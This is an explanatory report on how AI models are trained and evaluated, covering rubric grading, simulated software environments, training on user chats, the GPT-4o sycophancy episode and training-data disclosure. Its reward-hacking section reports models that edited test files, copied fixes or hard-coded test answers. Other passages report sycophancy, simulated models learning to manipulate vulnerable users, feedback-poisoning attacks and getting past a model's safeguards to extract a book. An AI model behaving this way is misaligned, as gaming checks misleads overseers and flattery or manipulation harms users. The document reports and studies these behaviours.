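Requests for medical advice or legal memos rarely have one correct answer. An expert can instead write a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, and a model judges which criteria an answer meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested this at Scale AI with 7 to 20 criteria per request. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3, while avoiding a known mistake had a weight of 0.9. The score is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria.

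In an invented example, a parent asks, "Can I bake honey into bread for my eight-month-old?" and the model answers, "No. Babies shouldn't have honey until they are a year old."

| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Advises against honey before the age of one | 1.0 | Yes |
| Explains the risk of infant botulism, a rare but serious illness | 0.7 | No |
| Avoids claiming that baking makes honey safe | 0.9 | Yes |

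The score is 1.9 / 2.6, or 0.73. A blank answer would score 0.35, because it also avoids the mistake, while an answer that explains botulism well but concludes that baked honey is safe would score only 0.27. The formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the same property, so the choice of weights needs some care.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on 3,500 requests from HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. They tested it on 1,000 others.

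| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| A model gives each answer one overall score | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics clearly beat a single unguided score, and so did giving the grader a reference answer. A model given a good answer wrote rubrics about as useful as the human ones, so experts may be able to supply answers and leave the criteria to a model. HealthBench favours rubrics somewhat because it uses them for its own scores, but training with rubrics also brought a relative gain of up to 7% over a single score on a multiple-choice science test.

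Other developers combine the two kinds of grading. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study in which training on both checkable problems and rubric-graded questions worked better than training on either alone. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), a single rubric can contain both kinds of criteria. Code checks the criteria that it can compare with a known target, and a model judges the rest.

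### Simulated software

To train a model to operate software, developers need a safe copy of that software. In a talk published by AI Engineer, Will Brown of the company Prime Intellect describes a training environment as a task, a "world" such as a code base or a set of applications, and a scoring rule. An environment might be an imitation online shop in which the model has to refund a customer's second order. The grader can then check that the shop's database shows exactly one refund of the right amount. Each attempt starts with a fresh copy of the shop.

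The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that an imitation website costs about $20,000 and reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds, which implies a total of at least $4 million. A laboratory can reuse these websites for later models. Suppliers also build versions of workplace programs such as Slack, Salesforce and Gmail. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people from laboratories and suppliers for *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, and found that office work had become a major area of growth after mathematics and code.

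The suppliers include newer specialists as well as the labelling companies described earlier. One specialist, Bespoke Labs, raised $40 million from investors including people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*. The closed laboratories don't publish how many environments they use. The best clue to their spending comes from The Information, cited by Barber and Denain, which reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

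Computing adds to the cost. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that a laboratory will spend $2,400 on running each task over its lifetime, assuming five training runs, 64 attempts per run, and 500,000 tokens per attempt at $15 per million tokens. Mechanize takes the figure of 64 attempts from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek used 16, which would reduce the total to $600. Mechanize builds such tasks, so it benefits if laboratories conclude that cheap ones cost more in the end.

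### Passing without doing the task

Getting a high reward without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. DeepSeek avoided reward models for mathematics and code because its models learned to exploit them, but fixed tests have loopholes too. A model could pass the Django tests by rejecting only the exact username they contain.

*LEGO-RL* (2026), a paper on training models to write software, lists several that the developers found in their own system. The rates are from before they added the defences.

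| Problem | Rate | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads the fix in the project's saved history | 4.6–20.5% | Hide the history during the attempt |
| The model edits the test files | 2.4–19.4% | Withhold the tests and undo any changes to them |
| The model downloads the fix | 1.9% | Block internet access |
| The grader applies the correct fix itself | 2.5% | Remove the affected tasks |

The last problem is the developers' mistake, since it lets any attempt pass. Benchmarks have similar loopholes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, after some models copied solutions from project histories.

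Weak tests are harder to notice. Rajan had Claude models try to write incorrect code that would pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, then compared how that code and the official fix behaved. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22% of the tasks and the newer Sonnet 5.5 on 58%. Both could see part of the official fix, which a model in training normally couldn't, and without it Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32%. Some differences may be harmless, because two valid fixes can behave differently in unusual cases.

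An attack shows only what could get past a grader, so Rajan also examined attempts that open projects had kept for training because they passed the tests. Of 873 SWE-smith attempts whose code differed from the known fix, 6.9% were wrong. The rates were 5.4% in R2E-Gym and 2.3% in a collection from Nvidia. One program checked for the tests' random numbers and returned answers from a prepared table. Models made the final judgments about which attempts were wrong, and a second reviewing model's verdicts would put the SWE-smith figure between 6.4% and 10.5%.

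It is less clear how much damage this does. Rajan cites evidence that models that learn to cheat at coding tasks can start to misbehave in other ways, but also cites an experiment on short programming problems in which leaky tests changed later scores by only 0.2 points.

### Tests that reject good answers

Graders can also reject correct work. OpenAI's engineers reviewed 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the fault report. In training, a model would lose reward for a correct fix that used another name. The rate for all 500 tasks is probably lower, because the team chose tasks that were hard for o3, but these flawed tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark.

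In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* compares two reviews of the benchmark's 731 tasks. In one, models investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final decision, with 27.4% judged broken. In the other, software engineers judged 34.1% broken. When the models identified a type of fault, the engineers' judgments overlapped with theirs in 74% of cases. The reviews differed most on tests that let incomplete fixes pass, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the models in 4.1%.

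### Repairing the graders

Developers can have a model write extra tests to catch wrong solutions, but they have to check those tests too. Rajan ran 105 such tests on the official fixes, and 62% rejected the correct code. A model used to judge whether the new tests blocked particular wrong solutions was right in only 31 of the 61 cases that could be checked by running the code. It marked seven faulty tasks as repaired, but only one was.

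Running every new test on both a correct and an incorrect solution works much better. With this check, Rajan produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes found in SWE-smith's data. Human repairs can also leave gaps. The maintainers of SWE-Bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 tasks, but Sonnet 5.5 could cheat on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the new version.

Some graders are hard to cheat. On a set of science tasks, an agent with an hour for each attempt failed to cheat on any of the 61 it finished. Rajan then altered the correct outputs, for example by scaling the numbers or replacing them with blanks, and found that 5 of 40 graders accepted clearly wrong results. One of them checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full marks to a table whose main results were missing.

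## Do models learn from their users?

Companies train chatbots on many people's conversations, but later and in bulk, usually under rules that let some users refuse. When one person corrects a chatbot, its answers to everyone else don't change right away.

Suppose a chatbot gives the wrong oven temperature for sourdough, then gives a better one after a user points out the mistake. Someone else who asks the same question a minute later gets an answer from the same model weights. What happens to the correction depends on where the company stores it.

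| Where the correction is | Whose answers it can affect | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | That user's | Until the conversation ends |
| The product's saved memory | That user's | Until someone deletes it |
| Data for a later training run | Potentially everyone's | As long as people use the resulting model |

Memory and training usually have separate controls. In ChatGPT, OpenAI puts the memory settings under "Personalization" and the training setting under "Data controls", so switching off one doesn't switch off the other.

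The popular belief that chatbots learn from their users as they talk has some history behind it. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that was supposed to learn from the people it talked to, and withdrew it within a day because users had got it to post racist messages. The main chatbots today run on weights that stay fixed during use, partly so that developers can test a version before the public uses it.

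### What the companies may use

The rules for consumer accounts differ mainly in how a user can refuse and how long the company keeps the text. OpenAI last updated *How your data is used to improve model performance* in March 2026, and Google last updated its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* in October 2026. Anthropic's rules date from *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, published in August 2025. Meta lists people's interactions with its AI features among the training data it adds continuously.

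| Company | Does it train on consumer chats? | How long does it keep them? | What can rating an answer release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, plus up to 30 days | The whole conversation |
| Anthropic | Yes, if the training setting is on | Five years with the setting on, 30 days with it off | The whole conversation, for five years |
| Google | Yes, while "Keep activity" is on | 18 months by default, or 72 hours with the setting off | The last 24 hours of chats |
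| Meta | Yes, but people in the EU and UK can object | Users can delete their prompts | The feedback, in addition to the chat |

Opting out generally applies only to the future. OpenAI stops training on new conversations, but a model already trained on the old ones keeps whatever it learned. OpenAI and Google also offer temporary chats, which they don't use for training.

Companies may train on chats from users who have opted out if those users send feedback. When a Gemini user who has turned Keep activity off sends feedback, Google collects their last 24 hours of chats, including uploaded files and material from connected apps. Trained staff review this data, and Google may keep it for up to three years and use it to improve its models. A user who complains about a bad recipe could therefore also give Google a medical question they asked that morning. OpenAI's help pages have also warned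 that a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can make the whole conversation available for training, even if the user has opted out.

Google is unusually open about human review. Its reviewers judge whether answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which are close to the demonstrations that annotators write. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. Deleting a chat doesn't delete a copy that someone has already reviewed. Even with Keep activity off, staff may read chats for safety reasons, and the setting doesn't control Google's use of chats to create anonymised data.

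Meta also uses both people and automated tools to review AI interactions, according to its *Privacy Matters* (2023). For Meta's smart glasses, a separate setting affects whether workers can review a user's photos and videos, as Bell (2026) explains in *How to stop Meta training its AI models*.

### Anthropic's change of default

Until 2025, Anthropic trained on consumer chats only in limited cases, such as when a user had chosen to allow it. In August 2025 it asked all users of its Free, Pro and Max plans to decide whether to allow training on their chats. Existing users had until October 8, extended from September 28, and after that they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. The pop-up that asked for their choice had a large "Accept" button and a smaller training switch that was already on, according to news reports.

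Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, describes it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Both descriptions are accurate, but the change of default probably matters most for the amount of data, since many people leave a default alone. The new terms covered only new or resumed chats, so reopening an old conversation could bring it into the training data. Anthropic doesn't use deleted conversations for future training. If a user opts out, Anthropic can still train on feedback they submit and conversations flagged in safety reviews.

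### Business accounts and Meta's exceptions

OpenAI and Anthropic don't train on business customers' data by default, and Google has separate terms for work and school accounts. OpenAI says organisations that use its models through its API can choose to share feedback, test data, or inputs and outputs. Businesses are likely to have more bargaining power than individuals, and many couldn't use a chatbot for confidential work without such terms. If an employee pastes a work document into a personal account, the consumer terms apply.

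Meta's rules are less favourable. When a customer chats with a business that uses Meta's AI, Meta may use the messages and feedback to improve its models. In October 2026, Meta published terms that let it use content from websites linked to business accounts. After a backlash, it postponed the terms to November 20, removed the word "train" and limited the uses to advertising and business products. Cole (2026) points out in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* that the revised wording still leaves Meta plenty of room to use the content to develop products.

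Cole found an option to object to AI training when her connection appeared to come from London, but not when it came from the United States. Even then, the form rejected her US account. In *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), clarified in March 2026, Meta promises not to train on private messages unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI, so even when people in Europe object, a friend can release what they wrote in a group chat.

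### Ratings, retries and accepted code

Explicit feedback includes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and choices between two answers. A choice is much like an annotator's preference label, but a thumbs-up has no rejected answer to compare it with. Developers can still use thumbs-up ratings by training a reward model to predict the probability that an answer will get one.

Most users never rate an answer, so companies also look at implicit feedback, meaning what people do next. A user might ask for another attempt, rewrite the question, copy the text or accept a suggested line of code. These signals are plentiful but ambiguous. A user who asks for another attempt may think the first was wrong, or may want a second poem to compare with it. A programmer may accept a block of code and then replace most of it.

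OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a rare official example of a system learning from its users. When GPT-5 launched, ChatGPT used a router, a program that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model. OpenAI trained the router continuously on which answers people preferred, when they switched models by hand, and whether answers were correct. User behaviour therefore changed which model people got, but not necessarily what either model had learned.

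Users also give feedback in words, such as "that's not what I asked". In 2024, Shachar Don-Yehiya and colleagues annotated a sample of public conversations and found feedback of this kind in as many as 30% of them. Yuhan Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that using the content of users' complaints improved models on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Some complaints may reflect an unclear request more than a bad answer.

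Companies filter conversations before training, but publish few details. OpenAI takes steps to reduce personal information, and Anthropic uses automated tools to remove or obscure sensitive data. Developers also have to guard against deliberately false feedback. In a 2025 experiment by Almog Hilel and colleagues, a single user planted a false claim by asking the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then upvoting the false one whenever it appeared. After training on these votes, the model was more likely to repeat the falsehood to other people who had not made that request.

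Here the model did learn from its users, as many people believe models do, but only because the researchers trained it on the users' votes. A company can make the attack harder by limiting each person's influence, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, and by checking facts separately from popularity.

### What the conversations contain

Companies don't publish their logs, but some researchers have collected conversations with users' consent. The best-known collection is WildChat, which Wenting Zhao and colleagues released in 2024. They offered free access to ChatGPT through a public website to people who agreed to let them record and share the conversations. They collected a million conversations in 68 languages, with more than 2.5 million exchanges from about 200,000 internet addresses.

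Writing help, including fiction, was by far the most common kind of English request in WildChat. Programming made up about 7%. Automatic detectors marked more than 10% of users' messages as toxic. The site didn't require an account, which probably attracted more people who didn't want their messages linked to their names. WildChat is therefore a poor guide to the exact proportions in a company's logs, but it does show the kinds of messages a filter has to handle. The Olmo team used WildChat prompts for training.

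Personal details also appeared in less obvious places. Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues found them in 48% of the WildChat translation requests they studied and 16% of the code-editing requests. People paste in letters to be translated, for example, and the letters contain names. Removing names and addresses doesn't remove all the sensitive information, because users also discussed their sexual preferences and drug use in detail.

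### Updating a model every few hours

A few products come much closer to learning continuously from their users. Cursor, a program for writing code, has a feature called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit. In September 2025 the company described how it trains the model behind Tab on what users accept. It releases a version, collects users' responses, updates the weights and releases the result. Releasing a version and gathering the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours.

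Cursor wanted Tab to stay silent unless a suggestion had at least a 25% chance of acceptance. It could get this behaviour by giving an accepted suggestion a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions in total while seeing far fewer bad ones. That is a useful improvement, but the higher acceptance rate seems to come largely from knowing when to stay silent.

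Acceptance is a reasonable measure of a code suggestion because the programmer can usually see whether it fits, but approval is a riskier measure of a conversation. In 2025, Eric Han and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model to predict when users would give a chatbot's message a "Love" reaction, then used it alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. Love reactions rose by 28% in tests with real users. Training too hard for reactions led to reward hacking, however, so the researchers had to balance the rewards carefully.

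### How ChatGPT became a flatterer

OpenAI got that balance wrong in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

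The update combined several changes, including newer data and better use of memory and user feedback. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

As an invented example, suppose a user shares a bad business plan. The main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the reward based on ratings gives the honest answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9.

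| Weight of user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The larger weight makes training favour flattery, although neither reward has changed. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights or an experiment that separates the effects of the changes, so the ratings probably contributed but haven't been shown to be the only cause. Paid annotators also tend to favour agreement, and ChatGPT had shown signs of the problem earlier. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), traces some of the first warnings to emails that OpenAI's leaders received in March.

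Simulations by Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues in 2024 make the explanation more plausible. Models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to manipulate them for approval. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, a model could learn to recognise and target them while behaving well with everyone else. A company that looked only at average ratings would probably miss this.

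### What the tests missed

The update did well in OpenAI's usual automatic evaluations and A/B tests. The A/B tests compared the responses of users who got the new version with those of other users. But no test in the release process measured sycophancy, and the A/B tests relied partly on the same kind of approval that the model had been trained to increase. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this "the wrong call".

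According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, a version of ChatGPT labelled "HH" did best in A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too sycophantic and advised against releasing it, but managers reportedly approved it to improve engagement. OpenAI's own account mentions testers' worries about tone but puts more weight on gaps in testing. In both accounts, OpenAI chose favourable test results over the judgment of people who had spent time using the model.

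The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions added to each conversation, which reduced the problem without any training. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o. This took only about 24 hours because the earlier weights still existed. The Decoder notes that the restored version also had problems with sycophancy.

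### What OpenAI changed

In its first response, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. A few days later, the company added that behaviour problems such as deception and sycophancy could now block a release, even if the A/B tests looked good. It also planned tests for sycophancy, a trial stage for volunteers, and fuller announcements of small updates.

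For GPT-5, released that August, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the average score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's fast model. This is weak evidence because the model was trained using a similar score. Early measurements on real conversations are more convincing, though OpenAI made them itself. Sycophancy was 69% less common in conversations with free users and 75% less common in those with paying users.

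OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back after complaints from paying subscribers, some of whom preferred its conversational style. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13.

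## How can outsiders know what a model was trained on?

Outsiders can find evidence of what a model was trained on in the developer's disclosures, tests on the model and court records. Asking the chatbot itself doesn't work well, because the model has no list of its sources.

### Three levels of openness

| Level | Examples | What the developer releases about the data |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Olmo 3, K2-V2, Apertus | The training text, or scripts that rebuild it, plus the processing code |
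| Open weights | Gemma 4, Qwen3 | A general description, though anyone can run tests on the model itself |
| Closed | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3 Pro | A general description |

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues released both the 9-trillion-token data pool and the final training mix, so outsiders can see what the team left out as well as what it used. They also published training logs, intermediate versions of the model, and a 150-billion-token sample for researchers with less computing power.

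Releasing a model's full training data lets researchers check results they would otherwise have to take on trust. Ettinger and colleagues cite experiments in which open-weight models improved at mathematics even when the rewards had nothing to do with the right answers. One possible explanation is that the test questions were already in the models' undisclosed training data. Researchers can check for this with Olmo 3 by searching its published training data for the test questions.

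Even when a developer releases all of a model's training data, outsiders can't always trace where that data came from. Olmo 3, for example, was trained partly on solutions generated by Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and Alibaba hasn't published that model's training data.

### What the model cards leave out

Closed laboratories publish a system card or model card with each major model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the data in one sentence, which mentions "diverse datasets" and filtering, in part to reduce personal information. Nine months earlier, the *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) was more specific, listing public internet text, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers.

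Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, describes "a proprietary mix" of material from the open web, text written by other models, and public and private datasets. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists public datasets, crawled pages, licensed data and user data. Some later Google cards refer readers to older ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card*, for example, refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for training data.

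These statements leave out:

- the names of the websites, publishers and books
- the number of tokens, and the share from each source or language
- the amount of synthetic text
- the thresholds used in filtering.

### Europe's public summaries

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, even if the model's weights are open. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), the six-page template for this summary covers public and private datasets, crawled pages, user data and synthetic data, as well as how the provider handles opt-outs and illegal content. The template requires less detail about licensed data.

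In the template, the provider lists the top 10% of the domain names it crawled, ranked by how much content it took from each. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that it was unclear whether to rank text and images separately.

The requirement has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Older models generally have until August 2027 to comply (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

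Most large developers waited to publish summaries of their training data. Blankvoort and colleagues found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from a major developer. By early December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that seemed to need one. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

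The table compares OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) with Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content Claude Opus 5* (2026).

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Named public dataset | Common Crawl | Common Crawl |
| Crawler and period | GPTBot, about March 2013 to May 2026 | ClaudeBot, March 2024 to July 2026 |
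| Main websites crawled | Types of site, but no names | Types of site and endings such as ".com", but no names |
| User data | ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs | Chats and coding sessions that users allow or send as feedback, and employees' use of internal models |
| Source of synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed models | Unnamed models, some unreleased |
| Other sources | Work by experienced professionals, among others | "Acquired physical texts" |

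These summaries contain more information than the system cards, but they are still vague. "More than 10 trillion" is the template's highest range, so a model trained on 11 trillion tokens and one trained on 100 trillion would fall in the same range. OpenAI's crawling period begins more than two years before the company was founded, and OpenAI doesn't explain in the summary who collected the early pages.

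AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, and that most didn't identify which Common Crawl archives they had used. If a provider named the archives, a site owner could look up which pages they contain, though not which pages survived filtering.

AI Accountability Lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. Apertus got an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, GPT-6 Astra a C+ and a D+, and Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+. Gemma 4, whose weights are public, got the same C+ and C as the closed Gemini 3 Pro. The lab's *Gemma 4* notes that Google's two summaries are almost identical. The grades reflect the lab's own criteria, and a low grade doesn't mean a provider has broken the law.

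### California's law and xAI's challenge

California's AB 2013, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 points, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, and whether the data includes copyrighted works, personal information or synthetic material. The law applies to systems offered to Californians and released or substantially changed since the start of 2022. It provides no standard form and sets no specific penalty.

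Elon Musk's company xAI sued in late December 2025, arguing that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, forced it to speak, and was too vague. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He found that xAI had described its supposed secrets too generally to show that the law would expose them. xAI has since published an EU summary for Grok 4.5, which suggests it can describe its data in broad terms without giving away much of value.

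### Transparency scores

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, 20 of them about data. Training data was among the least transparent subjects. The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.7, but the researchers had rewritten the indicators and added companies, so the fall doesn't come only from companies disclosing less. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

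In the data scores of Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google got a point for disclosing its crawler and how to opt out, but none for its public datasets, which it declined to name.

Major open-weight developers DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30, so releasing weights didn't guarantee a high score. IBM scored high, but the Dublin researchers couldn't find EU summaries for four of its recent Granite models, so a company with a high score hasn't necessarily met its legal duties.

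### Searching an open corpus

When the corpus is public, outsiders can search it for a document directly. In 2025, Jiacheng Liu and colleagues released OLMoTrace, which finds long word-for-word matches between a model's answer and its training text. It uses a sorted index much like the suffix array that Olmo 3's developers used to find repeated passages. For each answer, it took about 4.5 seconds to search an earlier Olmo model's 4.6 trillion training tokens.

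A match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that the model got its answer from the matching document. The search also misses passages that express the same idea in different words.

Journalists can use open corpora too. In 2023, *The Washington Post* and Ai2 ranked the websites in C4, Google's cleaned web corpus. A site for pirated e-books ranked 190th out of about 15 million, and the copyright symbol appeared more than 200 million times in the corpus.

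### Extracting memorised passages

If the corpus is secret, a researcher can give the model the beginning of a passage and see whether the model continues it word for word. In 2025, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues tested open-weight models by giving them 50 tokens from a book and calculating the probability that they would produce exactly the next 50. A 50% chance of getting all 50 right requires an average probability of about 98.6% per token, since 0.986^50 is roughly 0.5.

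By this standard, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book. A model could hardly do that without training on the text, but the text might have come from a pirated copy, a purchased one or long quotations on fan sites.

Failure to extract a book is weak evidence that it wasn't in the training data. The same model had memorised just 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in the copyright case against Meta, even though Meta had copied the plaintiffs' books to train its models.

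Closed models are harder to test because companies block many attempts to reproduce books. In January 2026, Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues reported recovering nearly 96% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting around its safeguards, but only 4% from GPT-4.1. The difference may reflect the safeguards as much as the training data.

### Was this document used?

A membership test is meant to detect whether a particular document was in the training data, even if the model can't reproduce it word for word. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts the document, because the average penalty per token should be lower for text the model has trained on.

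Researchers often measure these tests by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training document gets a higher membership score than a randomly chosen unused one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In 2024, Michael Duan and colleagues tried several tests on models trained on The Pile, using held-out documents from the same sources for comparison. Most AUCs were below 0.6.

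The signal is weak because a model may train on a document only once among billions of others. Predictable text such as "Preheat the oven to 220 degrees" will get a low penalty whether or not the model trained on that particular recipe. A news article that wasn't in the training data may also share many sentences with one that was.

Many tests had looked much better because their developers compared training documents with unused ones that differed in other ways. In one popular benchmark, the training documents were Wikipedia articles about events before 2017, and the unused ones were about events from 2023 onwards. In 2024, Debeshee Das and colleagues built a program that separated them by looking for dates, without using the language model. When allowed to wrongly flag 5% of the unused articles, it identified about 95% of the training articles, while the best published test identified 43%.

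Testing many documents together works better than testing them one at a time. Pratyush Maini and colleagues combined several weak tests across whole collections and could tell parts of The Pile that a model was trained on from parts it wasn't, without false alarms. But an outsider needs similar text that the developer definitely didn't use. A novelist's unpublished drafts, for example, could mislead the test because they differ from the finished book.

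Website owners can prepare a fair comparison by generating random passages, publishing some and keeping the rest private. In 2024, Matthieu Meeus and colleagues planted such passages in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion weights. Their best AUC for telling planted passages from those left out was 0.75, but only for long passages repeated 1,000 times, which deduplication would probably remove.

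### Documents from lawsuits

Courts can order a company to produce records containing information that nobody could recover from the model. In a lawsuit by authors against Meta, the plaintiffs' lawyers used the company's internal records to argue that it had downloaded at least 81.7 terabytes from pirate libraries through a site called Anna's Archive. Much of that would have been page images and formatting, so the figure doesn't show how much text Meta trained on.

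Outsiders can also learn from court records how a company selects data. The Information reported testimony that Google used search data to pretrain the model behind its AI Overviews, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Deposition*. In an internal email about training Gemini, an employee wrote that search signals would help to "upweight good authoritative pages".

Evidence from lawsuits is often the most specific available, but it covers only what the parties dispute and often concerns older models. Much of it stays sealed. In 2024, lawyers for the *New York Times* and other newspapers said they had spent more than 150 hours searching OpenAI's training data on computers that OpenAI provided, but the public can't run the same searches.

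### Why developers keep the data secret

Companies say that disclosing details about their training data would help their competitors. In 2023, OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding almost everything about GPT-4's training. The competition argument is fairly strong for keeping filtering methods, data mixtures and expensive expert-written tasks private. It is weaker for the names of crawled websites, which reveal little about how a company turned their pages into a good corpus.

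Disclosure also creates legal risk. Meta named Books3 in its first Llama paper, and authors cited the paper when they sued the company. The Llama 2 paper, published five months later, didn't name its sources, though the timing doesn't prove that Meta was worried about lawsuits. Critics reply that this is why disclosure should be compulsory, because copyright owners can't enforce their rights if they don't know who used their work. EU lawmakers gave a similar reason for requiring the summaries.

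Google argues that detailed reporting could "facilitate data poisoning and privacy-related attacks". Some evidence supports this. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could have bought enough expired web domains for about $60 to control 0.01% of the images in either of two public datasets. The datasets were lists of web addresses, so anyone who downloaded the images later would have got the attacker's replacements. But publishing a source after training can't change the finished model. Security therefore justifies withholding exact addresses and future crawl dates better than it justifies refusing to name any websites.

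Small developers published their summaries before most of the large companies did, even though producing one takes work. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), an article in Tech Policy Press, argues that well-funded laboratories should be able to produce them too. If some details really are sensitive, a regulator or independent auditor could inspect the data in private, as the newspapers' experts did at OpenAI.
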